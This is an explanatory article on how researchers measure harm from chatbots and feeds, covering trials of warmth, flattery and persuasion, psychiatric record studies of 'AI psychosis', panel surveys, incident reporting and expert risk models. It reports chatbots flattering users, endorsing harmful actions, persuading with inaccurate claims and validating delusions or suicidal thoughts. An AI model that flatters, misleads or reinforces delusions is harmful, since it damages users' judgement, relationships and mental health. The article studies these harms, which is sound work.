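Whether the chatbot harmed a student depends on what that student would have done otherwise. A student who would have written in a journal lost nothing by using Sam, but one who would have texted a classmate missed most of the improvement. The University of British Columbia, where the researchers work, notes in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that the trial doesn't show that chatbots harm people or make them lonelier.

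Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a grader scoring only the messages would probably have preferred the chatbot, the opposite of the experiment's ranking. But the students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, and the researchers suspect that giving support is part of what makes people less lonely.

Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have given them an advantage over the chatbot. Most participants also weren't very lonely at the start. An isolated 80-year-old has fewer people to text than a student does, so for that person the journal may be a more realistic comparison for the chatbot.

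### Warmer and colder versions of one model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how warm a chatbot was. They altered the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely downloadable model, to produce five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, and the warmest joked, talked about its feelings and tried to build a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

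People with the warmer versions were more attached to them. When the conversations ended, they were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale than people with the colder versions. But warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect within four weeks is very unlikely.

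Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. It appeared in 23% of participants. This is less than the 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated, since 68% of participants became sadder about parting and 41% liked the chatbot less over time. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person showed the pattern.

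Kirk and colleagues call this figure the "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology, but the pattern is a warning sign, not a decline in anyone's health. The evidence for the pattern is also fairly weak. Their one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, gave a P value of 0.025. An ordinary two-sided test would have given about 0.05.

The topic of conversation, which the researchers also randomised, did affect emotional health slightly. People who discussed emotional and personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. This gap may reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from the emotional conversations. Compared with a separate group who talked to the chatbot only once, people who had emotional conversations had about the same emotional health, and those who discussed politics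 had better emotional health. This second comparison is less reliable because the researchers didn't randomise people between the month of conversations and the single one.

### Flattering answers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side. In one, 800 Americans each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned either a version that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved. The first version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

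People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on feeling in the right and on willingness to repair the relationship were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined a quarrel and read a single reply.

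The experiments had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the 1.04-point difference could therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers also heard only one side of each real quarrel, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been right. They measured the effects immediately after one conversation, so the results don't show whether participants still felt the same way when they next met the other person.

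### Persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, one of the largest experiments on persuasion, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) also measured how long the effects lasted. They recruited 76,977 British adults and had language models try to change each person's mind on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Their opinions moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

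A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. If the same share of the average effect of 9.4 points lasted, between three and four points would remain, which is a lot for one conversation.

The models were most persuasive when their answers contained many factual claims, and those claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. About 30% of the claims made under such conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy itself didn't seem to persuade people, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

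Participants were paid to talk to the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would have a long political argument with one in their own time, so the probability of exposure could be much lower outside the experiment.

### Counting cases of psychosis

The harms that worry people most are too rare for any of these trials to detect. A meta-analysis of 177 studies found that about 26.6 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). Fang and colleagues' trial followed 981 people for four weeks, for a total of about 75 person-years. At the usual rate, about one participant would develop a psychotic disorder in every fifty trials of that size and length.

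The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the probability of the outcome without the chatbot and p₂ the probability with it. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If the chatbot doubles the rate, p₁ is 0.000266 and p₂ is 0.000532 over a year, so

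n ≈ 7.85 × 0.000798 / 0.0000000708 ≈ 88,000

In a trial of 176,000 people, about 24 in one group and 47 in the other would have developed a psychotic disorder after a year, so the result would depend on about 71 cases.

The answer also depends on where the trial takes place. Healio (2017) reports a study in which the yearly rate ranged from 6 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 46.1 in Paris. Smaller effects and shorter trials need far more people:

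| What the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Doubling within a year, at the Paris rate | 51,000 |
| Doubling within a year, at the pooled rate | 88,000 |
| Doubling within a year, at the Santiago rate | 390,000 |
| 50% increase within a year, at the pooled rate | 295,000 |
| 10% increase within a year, at the pooled rate | 6.2 million |
| Doubling within four weeks, at the pooled rate | 1.2 million |

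All these figures assume that participants follow their assignment for the whole trial. If a fifth of the control group used a chatbot anyway and a fifth of the chatbot group didn't, the difference between the two groups' rates would shrink, and detecting a doubling at the pooled rate would take about 246,000 people per group instead of 88,000.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could find that many people, but it would have more trouble identifying who had become ill, because someone in a psychotic episode may stop using the chatbot or not answer a survey.

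### Milder outcomes as substitutes

Few participants in a trial fall ill, so researchers usually measure something milder and more common, such as loneliness. Every participant's score then provides information, and a trial needs about 1,570 people per group to detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations.

The chatbot's effect on the milder outcome must predict its effect on the severe harm, which isn't guaranteed even if the two usually occur together. For example, in the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

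Something similar could happen with a chatbot. Suppose lonely people are more likely to develop delusions, and a chatbot keeps them company by agreeing with whatever they believe. They feel less lonely, so a trial that measures loneliness finds a benefit. But the chatbot also confirms the suspicions of the few who think their neighbours are spying on them. The trial doesn't detect this harm because the chatbot affects delusions directly, not by changing how lonely people feel.

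In the trials on companionship, some milder outcomes didn't predict later ones. In the student trial, the chatbot improved mood but not loneliness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth increased attachment without any detectable change in emotional health. Someone who had measured only sadness at parting would have inferred more harm than the trial detected, although attachment might damage emotional health over a year even if it doesn't over a month.

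A substitute measure is more convincing when it is closer to the harm. For psychosis, it could be a questionnaire about suspicious or grandiose thoughts, given several times over some months. Researchers would still need to know how often a higher score leads to illness, and whether that holds when a chatbot caused the increase. They should also compare how many people in each group have very high scores, not only the average scores.

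### Testing a safer version

Recruiting people at high risk would also allow a smaller trial. If 1% of participants would normally develop a psychotic disorder within a year, about 2,300 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But researchers who expected a doubling would expect the trial to cause about 23 extra cases, and no ethics committee should approve that.

Researchers have therefore kept their experiments mild. In the 2025 preprint of the flattery study, Cheng and colleagues say they focused on fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit participants' distress. Kirk and colleagues recruited from the general population and monitored participants' welfare throughout. These precautions are right, but they mean that the published effects come from conversations that were milder, and people who were mostly less vulnerable, than in the cases that cause most concern.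 Cheng and colleagues found that commercial chatbots also endorse plainly harmful actions, and warn that the effects in real life could be far more severe.

A company can test a safer version of its chatbot against the current one without exposing anyone to additional risk. For example, it could train a new version to question delusional beliefs, give it to a random half of users for a few months and leave the other half with the current version. Users also don't need to know which version they have, whereas people who give up a chatbot for an experiment always know they have done so, which can affect their survey answers.

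A trial that compares the current chatbot with a safer version measures how much harm the change prevents, not how much the chatbot causes in total. If the rates of harm are the same in both groups, the two versions could be harmless or equally harmful. This design can also need more people. If the current version doubles the rate of psychosis and the safer one removes half of the increase, the rates are 53.2 and 39.9 per 100,000, and the trial needs about 413,000 people per group.

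One objection to randomised experiments is that they can leave half the users with a chatbot that the company believes is worse. This objection is weaker when the company is unsure which version is better, or when it would have released the update gradually anyway and only picks at random who gets it first. The company should also have independent monitors who can end the trial early and give everyone the better version.

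Researchers could also pay heavy users to cut down, as they have paid people to leave Facebook. This would show more directly what the chatbot does to them, because it compares heavy use with lighter use. But people who have grown attached to a chatbot may be distressed when they lose it, so cutting down gradually, with the option to withdraw from the trial at any time, would be safer than stopping overnight.

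## Health records, long-term surveys and incident reports

Trials are too small to detect harms as rare as psychosis, so some researchers start with people who are already ill and try to work out whether a chatbot or a feed contributed. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that data from healthcare providers are probably the best way to learn how often chatbots harm patients.

### Psychiatric notes in Denmark

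*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes how three researchers at Aarhus University and its hospital (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. The records came from a Danish region of about 1.4 million people and covered September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers searched more than ten million staff notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings such as "ChatJPT". They got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.

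The researchers concluded that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Delusions got worse in 11 cases. In six, the chatbot seemed to worsen suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to self-harm. Five patients with eating disorders used chatbots to fixate on calories. A few others became more manic or used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

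The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. Psychiatrists have much more reason to record that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it was good company, so we can't conclude from the counts of 38 and 32 that chatbots harm more patients than they help.

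According to Aarhus University's press release, *New research*, the study does not document a direct causal relationship. Some of the 38 patients might have got worse anyway. Reiter, however, describes the 38 as cases where chatbot use "caused harm". Østergaard still thinks the evidence is strong enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That judgment seems reasonable as medical advice, though not as an estimate of how likely the harm is, because a doctor can tell a patient with schizophrenia to be careful without knowing how many of the 38 cases were coincidences.

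### A second hospital

For *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosis of psychosis. Three raters read the notes of the remaining 73 patients. They classified 28 as having "AI psychosis", which is not an official diagnosis and here means that chatbot use seemed to have brought on or worsened the symptoms. Another 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

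The study appeared as a preprint in June 2026 and in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the 28 cases came from 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, or about one in 7,700. The Danish figure of 38 in 54,000, or about one in 1,400, also includes eating disorders, suicidal thoughts and other problems, so the 11 Danish patients with worse delusions, about one in 4,900, are a fairer comparison. With so few cases, chance could explain the remaining difference.

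The raters thought the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases and set off new symptoms in three. A study that counted only new diagnoses could miss the worsening of an existing illness, which is the suspected harm in most of these cases.

About 61% of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (What is "AI psychosis"?), raises the possibility that doctors interview first-episode patients at greater length and so are more likely to record that they use a chatbot. If that were the whole explanation, first episodes should also have been common among the 17 patients whose recorded chatbot use was harmless,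 but only three of them were in their first episode. This supports Sheffield's explanation, although the numbers are small.

The timing of the cases is weaker evidence. Doctors saw 24 of the 28 patients after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. About 23 of the study's 40 months came after that release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in that period. Chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem also grew.

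Twenty-eight cases in 40 months is less than one a month at a large medical centre. That fits the experience of John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School. According to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), Torous expected a surge of such patients after reading the news but did not see one.

### Missed cases and coincidences

Neither hospital knows how many of its patients use chatbots, so its case count can't be converted into a probability of harm among users. The 38 Danish cases would be 0.18% of users if 40% of the patients used chatbots, but 1.4% if only 5% did.

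The count itself is also biased in two opposite directions. Doctors in the Danish region don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers found only patients who happened to mention one and whose doctor wrote it down. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". On the other hand, psychiatric patients often get worse for other reasons, and some of those who did were bound to be using a chatbot at the time. The number of attributable cases is

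attributable cases = recorded cases / (share of cases that doctors record) × (1 − share that would have happened anyway)

Nobody knows either share. Here is what some invented values do to the 38 Danish cases:

| Share recorded | Share that would have happened anyway | Attributable cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 8 |
| 1 in 2 | 20% | 61 |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 76 |
| 1 in 20 | 20% | 608 |

The first bias should shrink if doctors start asking every patient. Recorded cases will then rise even if chatbots become no more harmful. Østergaard thinks greater awareness among staff already explains part of the increase in the Danish notes.

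The second bias is harder to remove, because reading a patient's notes more closely doesn't reveal what would have happened without the chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's psychosis had two possible causes, drugs and a chatbot that agreed with the delusions. The doctors judged that the chatbot was one of several factors and not the main one, but another team might have weighed the factors differently. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does.

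Chat logs could help show whether a patient's delusions or heavy chatbot use came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by researchers at UCSF and Stanford to compare patients' logs with their treatment records. If a patient's messages were already delusional before the long nightly conversations began, the chatbot probably didn't start the illness, though it might have made it worse.

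### How many coincidences to expect

For a very popular product, the number of coincidences is enormous. Take the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in late 2025 and assume that:

- the same people use it every week for a year
- they develop psychotic disorders at the pooled rate of 26.6 per 100,000 a year
- ChatGPT has no effect on anyone's mental health

Then about 213,000 users (800,000,000 × 0.000266) would develop a psychotic disorder within the year, or about 4,100 a week. All of them would have used ChatGPT shortly before falling ill, and many would have told it about their suspicions, because people talk about what is on their minds. If journalists or medical journals reported one case in 1,000, they would publish about 213 accurate accounts a year of people who lost touch with reality while talking to ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT had caused none of the cases.

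Suppose instead that ChatGPT raises the rate by 10%. It would cause about 21,000 extra illnesses a year, but the number of stories would rise only from 213 to 234, a difference nobody could detect. Even a perfect count of new illnesses among users would not show whether ChatGPT had raised the rate, because the 95% confidence interval for the base rate corresponds to between 176,000 and 254,000 cases.

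In this example, a few hundred alarming stories are consistent both with no harm at all and with tens of thousands of people made ill. The assumption that users resemble the general population is doubtful, because users may be younger and psychosis often begins in early adulthood.

### Following the same people for a year

Researchers can study more common problems, such as loneliness, by surveying the same people several times rather than waiting for patients to appear in a clinic. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Each time, they asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, for example for company or advice about life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at any given time.

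*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who had increased their chatbot use also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. The relationship therefore seemed to run in both directions.

A single survey could not have separated these directions, because it shows only that lonely people use chatbots more. With repeated surveys, researchers can compare each person with their own average. In one common model, the prediction for the next survey is

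isolation above the person's usual level, next time = a × (isolation above usual now) + b × (chatbot use above usual now)

A positive *b* means that when people use chatbots more than they usually do, they later feel more isolated than usual. The *a* term accounts for isolation that persists. The estimate of *b* excludes lasting differences between people, such as shyness or an unhappy childhood, because they are part of each person's usual level.

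Even if chatbot use comes before isolation, another change during the year could have caused both. Someone whose closest friend gradually stops calling in March might start chatting to a bot in April and feel very isolated by August, all because of the friend. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and moving house, which rules out some of these explanations, but a survey can't ask about every change that might make someone's life worse.

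The result also depends on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. They found an effect of chatbot use when they used a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but they found no significant effect of chatbot use on connection. The broader measure is more stable, so it may change too slowly to show an effect over four months, or the first result may be partly noise. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and the year may have gone differently for those who dropped out.

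*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed the same students three times and found partly the opposite. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were later slightly less lonely, after adjusting for earlier answers. But they were also more socially anxious, and anxious students tended to become lonelier. Feeling supported by a chatbot is different from using one often, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together with the trials, they suggest that a large average effect on loneliness is unlikely, but that a small one in either direction is possible.

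### Social media and teenagers

Researchers have argued for years about similar data on social media and teenagers' mental health, and much of the disagreement is over the size of the effect. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt objected that this average mixes girls with boys, and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.2.

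The two figures are easier to compare in the same units. Explaining 0.4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Suppose wellbeing follows a bell curve, and compare heavy users (one standard deviation above average use) with light users (one below):

| Correlation | Heavy users among the worst-off tenth | Light users among the worst-off tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 11% | 9% |
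| 0.2 | 13.5% | 6.5% |

If social media caused even the smaller correlation, it would matter in a country with millions of teenagers, so "only 0.4%" sounds more reassuring than it should. But these correlations come from single surveys, and unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online.

Studies that follow the same children over time should help, but so far they disagree. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When children used social media more than usual, they had slightly more depressive symptoms a year later, but depressive symptoms did not predict later use. A University of Manchester study followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found no evidence that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression the next year.

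Age may change the direction of the effect. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* used the same kind of within-person model for 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98, surveyed four times over about ten years. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later. The difference may depend on what a video call replaces, which could be time alone for someone who can no longer easily leave the house and sleep for a 13-year-old.

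These studies mostly measure how long or how often people are online. They don't record what a recommender showed them, so an hour of messages from friends counts the same as an hour of dieting videos. As in the experiments on feeds, a small average effect could also hide serious harm to a minority.

### Incident databases

Incident databases collect individual cases in which an AI system may have caused harm, mostly from news stories. Examples include the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, and a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These databases are useful for discovering kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for, since a single well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can occur.

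Incident reports are a poor basis for counting harms. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) treats the Aarhus study itself as the incident, so 38 patients become one entry, which counts the same as a report about one person. The entry also states that chatbot use has "directly led" to worse mental health, a causal claim the researchers said they could not make. The number of entries also rises when journalists become more interested in AI, and few journalists cover harms such as a teenager sleeping badly because of a feed.

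Reports from the people affected contain more detail. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin et al., 2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots. The researchers judged that 102 of them involved delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned a death by suicide. The 55% with delusions can't be applied to users in general, because people who weren't harmed, including any whom a chatbot had talked out of a delusion, had no reason to submit a report.

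### How drug regulators use voluntary reports

Drug regulators have the same problem with missing denominators, and have found a partial way around it. Doctors, patients and companies send them reports of suspected side effects, and the regulators look for drugs with an unusually large share of one kind of report. The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (share of the drug's reports that mention the side effect) / (the same share for all other drugs)

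Suppose a regulator applies this method to 1,000 reports about chatbot A, 100 of which mention delusions, and 9,000 reports about other chatbots, 300 of which do. The shares are 10% and 3.3%, so the ratio is 3. A common rule treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. The regulator doesn't need to know how many people use each chatbot.

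A signal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish harm. If a newspaper reports that chatbot A makes people delusional, more of its users will report delusions, and the ratio will rise. The method can also miss harm. If every chatbot caused delusions at the same rate, the ratio would be 1 for all of them, so the regulator would also need to compare chatbots with other products.

A vaccine scare in 1999 shows why incident reports need investigation. American doctors had given infants about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated infants, 12 of them within a week of a dose. At the usual rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, about 15 cases would have occurred within a week of a dose even if the vaccine had no effect.

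The count was therefore no higher than expected by chance. But voluntary reporting systems miss many cases, so there could have been far more blockages than the 12 reported. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine and compared vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones. They found roughly one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. If they had only compared the number of reports with the expected number, they would have concluded that the vaccine was safe.

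### What chatbots and feeds would need

Lee reports that researchers at the University of Montreal have proposed a system like this for chatbots. It would depend first on doctors asking patients about their AI use. Sheffield wants psychiatrists to assess how much patients use AI and to check regularly, and Lee suggests adding the question to the first interview, alongside those about sleep and alcohol. The reports would also have to be more complete, since only 64 of the 185 that Morrin and colleagues analysed included how long the person had used the chatbot.

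A drug report can identify exactly what a patient took by naming the product and dose, but a chatbot's answers differ from user to user, and the company may change the model without telling anyone. A useful report about a chatbot would therefore need the date, the model version and, ideally, the conversation itself, shared with the patient's consent. Companies would also have to forward the complaints they receive, as drug makers must, and publish how many people of each age use each version. Without those user counts, investigators could find signs of harm but could not estimate its probability.

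Health services could record chatbot use for everyone they treat, including people who are not mentally ill. Investigators could then check whether new psychosis is more common among heavy users than among similar people who use chatbots little, and whether it tends to begin soon after heavy use starts. But early symptoms can also cause heavy use, and these checks would not rule that out.

Voluntary reporting would probably work much less well for feeds. It works best for rare, sudden harms, like a blocked bowel a few days after a vaccination. Heart attacks are so common in older people that few doctors would blame a painkiller for one, and it took randomised trials to show that the painkiller Vioxx was causing them. Anxiety and poor sleep are common among teenagers, and most teenagers have used several feeds for years, so neither they nor their doctors could tell which cases to report.

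## Expert judgement and risk models

Researchers have measured how often conversations with a chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, but nobody has measured how many of those conversations leave someone with lasting harm. An analyst who wants a probability for the whole chain of events leading to harm has to estimate the unmeasured steps, usually by asking experts, and combine those estimates with the existing measurements in a risk model.

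### Asking experts in rounds

The Delphi method collects estimates from a group of experts without letting the loudest or most famous dominate. Each expert answers anonymously, sees the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise. After a few rounds, the remaining differences are more likely to be real disagreements than misreadings of the question.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings and read one another's comments. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

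For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how bad they thought the harm would get within five years. They did this twice, first assuming "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

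Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons, and 12.8% for false information. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means

An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or similarly large damage to things like democracy or privacy. This definition equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. A reader of "10% chance of catastrophe" may imagine mass death when many of the experts were thinking of financial losses, and the percentages don't distinguish between the two.

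The results also depend on the threshold for catastrophic harm. In pilot tests, a financial loss counted as catastrophic above $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised this to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so they would almost certainly have counted as catastrophic. The change left a gap in the scale. "Severe" losses stop at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion is neither severe nor catastrophic.

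The experts were specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other AI researchers do. The team or a colleague invited 826 people, of whom 163 took part, and others volunteered through a public form. Each expert rated only risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do.

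They add that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. This is weak support because it would allow a true figure of 1% where the experts said 10%. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people.

An average can also hide deep disagreement. If a fifth of the experts say 46% and the rest say 1%, the average is 10%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that disagreement about severity was greatest over the probability of catastrophe. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 17% to 26%, shows how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth. Unlike Belief and Plausibility, the scale also gave experts no way to express ignorance, because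 they had to allocate all 100 points.

These estimates will be hard to check even in 2030. The experts weren't asked how likely at least one of the 24 catastrophes is. If the risks are independent, the average estimates imply a probability of at least 89%, so five years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. But if the risks all depend on a single cause, the probability could be as low as 22%, and the same five years would be weak evidence. If governments do take new measures, the business-as-usual estimates will also be impossible to test, because nobody will see what would have happened without those measures.

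The study's ranking of risks is more useful than its probabilities, but even the ranking fits feeds and chatbots poorly. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth when experts named the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by average severity. This may be partly because the severity scale's ten areas of harm include property damage and privacy but have no separate entry for mental health. An expert who expected chatbots to make millions of people slightly lonelier would have had trouble recording that harm on the scale.

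### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

Experts can usually estimate a single step better than a whole chain of events, so risk analysts break a harm into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That study was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.

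An event tree starts with an error or failure and follows its possible consequences. In an invented example, a chatbot recommends too high a dose of a painkiller to 1,000 people. If 70% of them check the packet and notice the mistake, 300 take the dose. If 10% of those fall ill, there are 30 illnesses. The probability of illness after a wrong answer is therefore 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%.

A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its causes, which it connects with AND and OR gates. For the user to fall ill, the chatbot must give a wrong dose AND the error must make the user ill. The chatbot might give a wrong dose because it gets the drug wrong OR because it misreads the user's weight. If the events are independent:

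P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

If the chatbot gets the drug wrong in 0.2% of answers and the weight wrong in 0.1%, it gives a wrong dose in about 0.3%. Multiplying this by the 3% from the event tree gives about nine illnesses per 100,000 answers.

Simple multiplication can go badly wrong when two steps share a cause. Suppose that people in a mental health crisis are both more likely to get a dangerous answer and more likely to act on one:

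| | Share of users | Get a dangerous answer | Would act on a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Not in crisis | 90% | 1% | 5% |
| All users | 100% | 1.9% | 9.5% |

Multiplying the averages in the last row gives a probability of harm of 0.18%. Calculating it separately for each group and adding the results gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.55%, which is three times as high.

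A Bayesian network avoids this error by making the shared cause explicit. It is a diagram in which each event has arrows from the things that influence it, and a table giving its probability for each combination of those influences. Here, "in crisis" would have arrows to both "gets a dangerous answer" and "acts on it". Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If someone has acted on a dangerous answer, the probability that they were in crisis is 92%, so protecting the tenth of users who are in crisis would prevent most of the harm.

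The probability tables in a Bayesian network quickly become unmanageable, because each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of rows. An event with ten such causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts may have to guess most of them. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, which is a serious limitation for modelling feeds, where what people watch changes what the feed shows them next.

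### Looking for hazards before estimating them

All these diagrams include only the failures that someone has thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses mostly on finding hazards systematically. Probabilistic risk assessment is the engineering term for using such methods to estimate the risk of nuclear plants, spacecraft and other complex systems.

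An assessor first goes through four aspects of an AI system: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of people's lives or society it could affect. The assessor then imagines one item at its highest plausible level, keeps everything else the same, and asks what harm becomes possible. For a companion app, one such item might be permission to send the first message. The app could then disrupt a lonely user's sleep by messaging them at three in the morning, which an app that only replies could not do.

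The assessor also looks for harms caused by a system's incompetence, such as a chatbot failing to recognise a suicidal message, and harms caused by its competence, such as a chatbot skilfully persuading a patient to stop taking their medication. Some harms need both, as when a chatbot is very persuasive but understands medicine poorly.

Next, the assessor traces how each hazard could lead to harm, working forward from the hazard with tools such as event trees and backward from the harm with tools such as fault trees. Wisakanto and colleagues list ways a risk can change as it spreads. In their example of biased medical diagnoses, small harms accumulate as more patients use the system, and the same errors appear in many hospitals at once because those hospitals use similar models. Small harms could also accumulate from a feed that causes each user to lose a little sleep every night.

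Finally, the assessor rates the likelihood and severity of each scenario and records the evidence and assumptions behind the ratings. Each rating is a band that covers about an order of magnitude, and a workbook combines the ratings into a report card. Bands this broad are appropriate when there are few data, but a company could halve a risk without changing its rating if, for example, the band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

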